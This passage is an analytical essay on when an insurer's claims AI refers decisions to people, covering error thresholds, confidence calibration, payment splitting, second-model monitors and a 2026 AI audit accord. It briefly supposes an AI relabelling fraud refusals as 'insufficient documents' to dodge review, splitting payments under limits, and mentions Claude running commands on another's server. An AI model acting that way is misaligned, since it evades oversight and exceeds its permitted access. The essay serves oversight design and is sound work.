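Suppose the AI uses last year's rate for the miles customers drive to a repair garage, and overpays 10,000 claims a month by $10 each. Each error is under the floor. Referring them all would cost $200,000 and save $100,000, so the AI is right not to refer them individually. But together they cost more than two and a half times as much as the 96 serious errors, and their total passes the $50,000 limit about halfway through the month. The AI could fix them all by asking a person one question about the mileage rate.

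The AI can't add up errors it doesn't know it is making, so the insurer has to estimate the total from a sample, as the pump maker's auditor did with the stock. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen claims that the AI settled alone, at a cost of $8,000, they will find about 100 with the wrong mileage. That implies overpayments of roughly $83,000 to $117,000 for the month, so even the low end is over the limit.

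Overpayments and underpayments should both add to the total. If the AI overpaid 5,000 customers by $10 and underpaid 5,000 others by the same amount, the insurer's costs would be correct, but 10,000 customers would have received the wrong amount.

The $50,000 limit is a convention, like the auditor's 5%. The ratio *c*/*L* would support a much lower limit, since a supervisor could spend a day tracing the cause, at a cost of $400, and recover that sum even if the errors cost only $1,000 a month. A sensible insurer might notify the supervisor at $1,000 and the head of claims at $50,000.

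### A $60 claim refused for fraud

A customer claims $60 for headphones lost on a train. The receipt number matches one in another customer's claim, and the AI concludes that there is a 90% chance the claim is false. If it refuses and is wrong, an honest customer loses $60. With a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is $6, well under the $20 cost of a review, so under the formula the AI could refuse without one.

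Under the list, the refusal still goes to the fraud team, for much the same reason that the pump maker's audit committee has to hear about an $1,800 holiday. The insurer would be accusing someone of a crime, and if it shares its fraud records, the customer may struggle to buy insurance elsewhere. If the AI is right, the two people using one receipt may be part of a fraud worth much more than $60.

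Software outside the AI can enforce this item by holding any refusal marked "suspected fraud" until a person approves it, but this relies on the AI to mark refusals correctly. An AI that has learned that fraud refusals take longer could refuse the same claim for "insufficient documents", much as the controller could call the holiday claim a mistake. The insurer should therefore include refusals on other grounds in its monthly sample.

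The insurer should base the list on what the AI can do to people and their money. The OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, takes a similar view in a new framework for its examiners, which mainly concerns the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 left out. Under the framework, a bank could have tighter controls where failure or misuse would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework is guidance and does not set each bank's thresholds.

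### Who hears, by when, and what the AI writes down

The time limit for reviewing a fraud refusal should start when the software logs the refusal, so that nobody can delay the start by thinking for longer. If the fraud team hasn't answered within a working day, the claim should go to the head of claims. The claim should stay open until somebody decides, because otherwise a busy team would approve refusals by ignoring them. Matters involving the claims department itself, such as an instruction to hold back payments until the next quarter, should go to the insurer's internal auditors.

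Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that the managers who run an operation should set its thresholds, because software suppliers and IT departments don't know what a false alarm or a missed problem costs. Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, is writing about factories, but the argument also applies to *c* and *L* at the insurer. It applies less well to the list, because a claims manager with a target for fast refusals has a reason to leave refusals off it. The board should therefore write the list.

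The written reason comes from the auditor's duty to explain to the audit committee why errors are immaterial. The AI could write a note only when it settles a claim despite an override, or when its estimated chance of error is between half the threshold and the threshold, because notes on every claim would make the useful ones hard to find. A language model's stated reasons for the same verdict can vary from run to run, so the note should mainly record the figures and facts the AI used, which a reviewer can check.

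The notes have to be written at the time of the decision. If the insurer asked the AI in June why it hadn't referred a claim in March, the AI would give a plausible explanation whether or not it had anything to do with the decision. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues more broadly that AI oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

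### When the AI's confidence is wrong

The calculation depends on *p*. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that costs rise with the size of the bias in either direction. If the claims AI estimated a 4% chance of error for the 1,000 riskiest claims, it would refer nothing, and the monthly cost would rise from $58,400 to $98,400. If it instead estimated a 6% chance for the claims with a true chance of 2%, the cost would be $94,400.

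An average can hide these errors. In their tests, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low for some kinds of loan application and as much as 27 points too high for some kinds of online comment. The insurer therefore has to check the AI's confidence separately for each kind of claim, and can then set a separate threshold for each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a similar remedy and showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best when the probability estimates are wrong.

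Telling the AI how much worse an error is than a review helps, but some models need to reason at length to use the information. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral and measured how often they chose correctly between acting and referring. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it was also set to reason for longer. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, barely improved until it could reason at length, and then rose from 62% to 79%. A simpler fix is to have the AI estimate only the chance of error and have ordinary software compare that estimate with *c*/*L*, which avoids arithmetic mistakes.

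A deeper problem with learning from referrals is that the insurer finds out whether the AI was right only about the claims that a person reviews. Suppose a new kind of claim comes in, the AI refers the first twenty, and the reviewers agree with it every time. The AI could conclude that it is always right about these claims and stop referring them. But an AI that is wrong about 10% of such claims has a 12% chance of getting twenty in a row right, and once it stops referring them, the insurer won't find out about its mistakes.

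Saketos and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid this trap. It acts on a cautious estimate of the AI's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as reviews come in. In a month of 40,000 claims with no backlog, their formula would require reviewers to find the AI correct on 253 claims at the same level of confidence, with no mistakes, before it could stop referring them at the 5% threshold. Those reviews would cost about $5,000, which is cheap if the claims are common, but an insurer that sees only thirty of them a year could not collect enough reviews.

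Even this algorithm assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same. If a chain of garages changed its invoices in May and the AI misread the new ones, an algorithm that had stopped referring such claims would not detect the errors. The random sample of 400 therefore has to continue for as long as the AI settles claims. Chow's paper helps interpret the results by showing how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases the machine sets aside at each threshold. If the AI's confidence is accurate, the claims it settles alone should contain about 96 serious errors in 39,000, or one in a sample of 400. Five or more would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would give the insurer good reason to distrust the AI's confidence estimates.

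### When reviewers are tired or behind

The formula assumes that a review always catches the error. If tired reviewers catch only half of errors, a referral is worth half as much, and the AI should refer a claim only when its chance of error is above 10%. The insurer can measure the catch rate by slipping claims with known errors into the queue. Panigrahi suggests tracking how long people spend on referred cases and whether the cases the system marked uncertain are the ones that needed correcting.

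A backlog also raises the threshold for referring a claim. Suppose each day a claim waits costs the insurer $2 in complaints and phone calls, and the queue is ten days long. Another referral then costs at least $40, and the threshold rises to 10%. Saketos and colleagues tested a threshold that adjusts this way on medical exam questions answered by a Qwen model. Accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers kept up, but it was essential to keeping costs low when they fell behind.

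A drawback of the adjustment is that an insurer with too few reviewers will have a long queue, so its AI will refer fewer claims, and the insurer can use the formula to justify leaving the rest unreviewed. The people who set the number of reviewers usually want to save money. The insurer should therefore exempt the list from the adjustment and tell its audit committee each month how far the threshold moved.

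### Split tasks and harms without a price

Splitting a larger action into smaller ones can bypass any limit on single actions. If a kitchen fire causes $9,000 of damage and the AI pays $4,500 for the cabinets and $4,500 for the appliances, neither payment reaches the $5,000 limit on the list. This can happen even when the AI isn't trying to avoid review. The insurer may have assigned the cabinets to one copy of the AI and the appliances to another, and neither copy has a record of the other's payment.

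The best protection against splitting is to add up payments by customer and by event, in a ledger that every copy of the AI writes to. This works well for money, because each payment has a recipient and a date, but less well when the parts look unrelated. The SEC has had the same trouble deciding which cyberattacks are related. Wider categories catch more splitting but also produce more false alarms. It is also useful to check whether the AI breaks work into smaller pieces after a limit takes effect, because a cluster of payments just under $5,000 would be much easier to spot in the insurer's own ledger than in the accounts of thousands of companies.

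Some harms have no agreed cost. The insurer can estimate what a complaint will cost, but not the distress of someone who spends a week in January without heating because the AI required another photograph of the boiler. Assigning $400 to that distress would make the formula work without settling how much the distress should count.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases that the system may hand over, which avoids the need to set a price. If the insurer's staff can carefully hear 300 cases a month, the AI could send them the 300 that look worst for the customer. It would then only have to rank the cases, which is easier than pricing them. But because the number is fixed, the staff would hear trivial cases in a quiet month and miss serious ones after a flood. The limit therefore suits common, moderate harms, and the insurer should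 use the list for grave ones.

Models may already treat some questions as unsuitable for calculation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. The models referred between 68% and 100% of them to people, and a hint about the likely accuracy of their predictions made little difference. This is encouraging, but a dilemma about a car crash is plainly a moral question, and models may not recognize one in a claim about a boiler, which looks like paperwork.

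### A second judge

The most serious difference between an AI and a company is that nobody may ever challenge the AI's judgment of how important its own acts are. Managers also judge their own errors, but an auditor reviews their reasoning, and a finance chief who calls a large error immaterial may have to defend that in court. Nobody will sue the AI, and a customer who is $10 short won't sue the insurer.

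Almost no securities cases reach trial, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. The insurer can also impose a faster consequence. If the monthly sample shows that the AI was wrong about more than 5% of the water-damage claims it settled alone, people handle all such claims until it does better. The AI's authority then depends on its results, regardless of how it interprets them.

This requires someone or something other than the AI to judge the sample, as an auditor does for a company. A second model is the cheapest choice, and Anthropic's coding agent already uses one, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the claims AI fails to refer 10 of the 100 claims it should have referred, and the second model, like Anthropic's, misses 17% of what it should catch. About two claims would get past both models if their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten could if the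 models learned from similar data and miss the same kinds of claims.

An insurer that wanted an independent second judge would use a model from another developer or, better, have people check at least part of the sample. The second judge would choose which claims to check, read each claim before seeing the AI's reasoning, and report to the audit committee rather than to the claims manager, whose costs rise with every referral. The OCC's framework also has a component on internal audit and independent challenge.

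### Six companies and their auditors

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's name for AI) of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. The companies set up controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone and makes sure that problems get fixed.

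The accord's structure resembles public-company reporting, with its management, internal audit, outside auditor and audit committee. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

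The auditors' subject is narrower than escalation. The controls include ones to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so an auditor might examine how Claude came to run commands on somebody else's server. The commitment covers developers but not the businesses that use their models, so the audits wouldn't examine whether an insurer's AI should have referred a $60 claim. The work resembles an audit of a company's internal controls, but without the three grades of flaw that determine whether the audit committee or the public must be told.

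People who sell this kind of audit have pointed out other gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and issue a favourable report that customers mistook for approval of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but Enron, which paid its auditor for both advice and an opinion, supports the concern about conflicts of interest.

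Tom Wheeler, who doesn't sell audits, similarly argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Twelve days before the signing, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. FASB and the PCAOB provide roughly that arrangement for company accounts, though doubts about the PCAOB's recent inspections suggest that a separate body doesn't guarantee independence.

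An auditor free to choose the scope of an audit could test escalation directly by reading a random sample of transcripts that a company's monitors did not flag. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. If the auditor read 500 of the rest and found one that a manager would have wanted to see, that would suggest the monitors miss between 100,000 and 200,000 such transcripts a week, at least as many as they flag. An estimate from a single case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the auditor would need to read several thousand transcripts to get a reliable one. The December commitment lets each company decide whether to pay for that.
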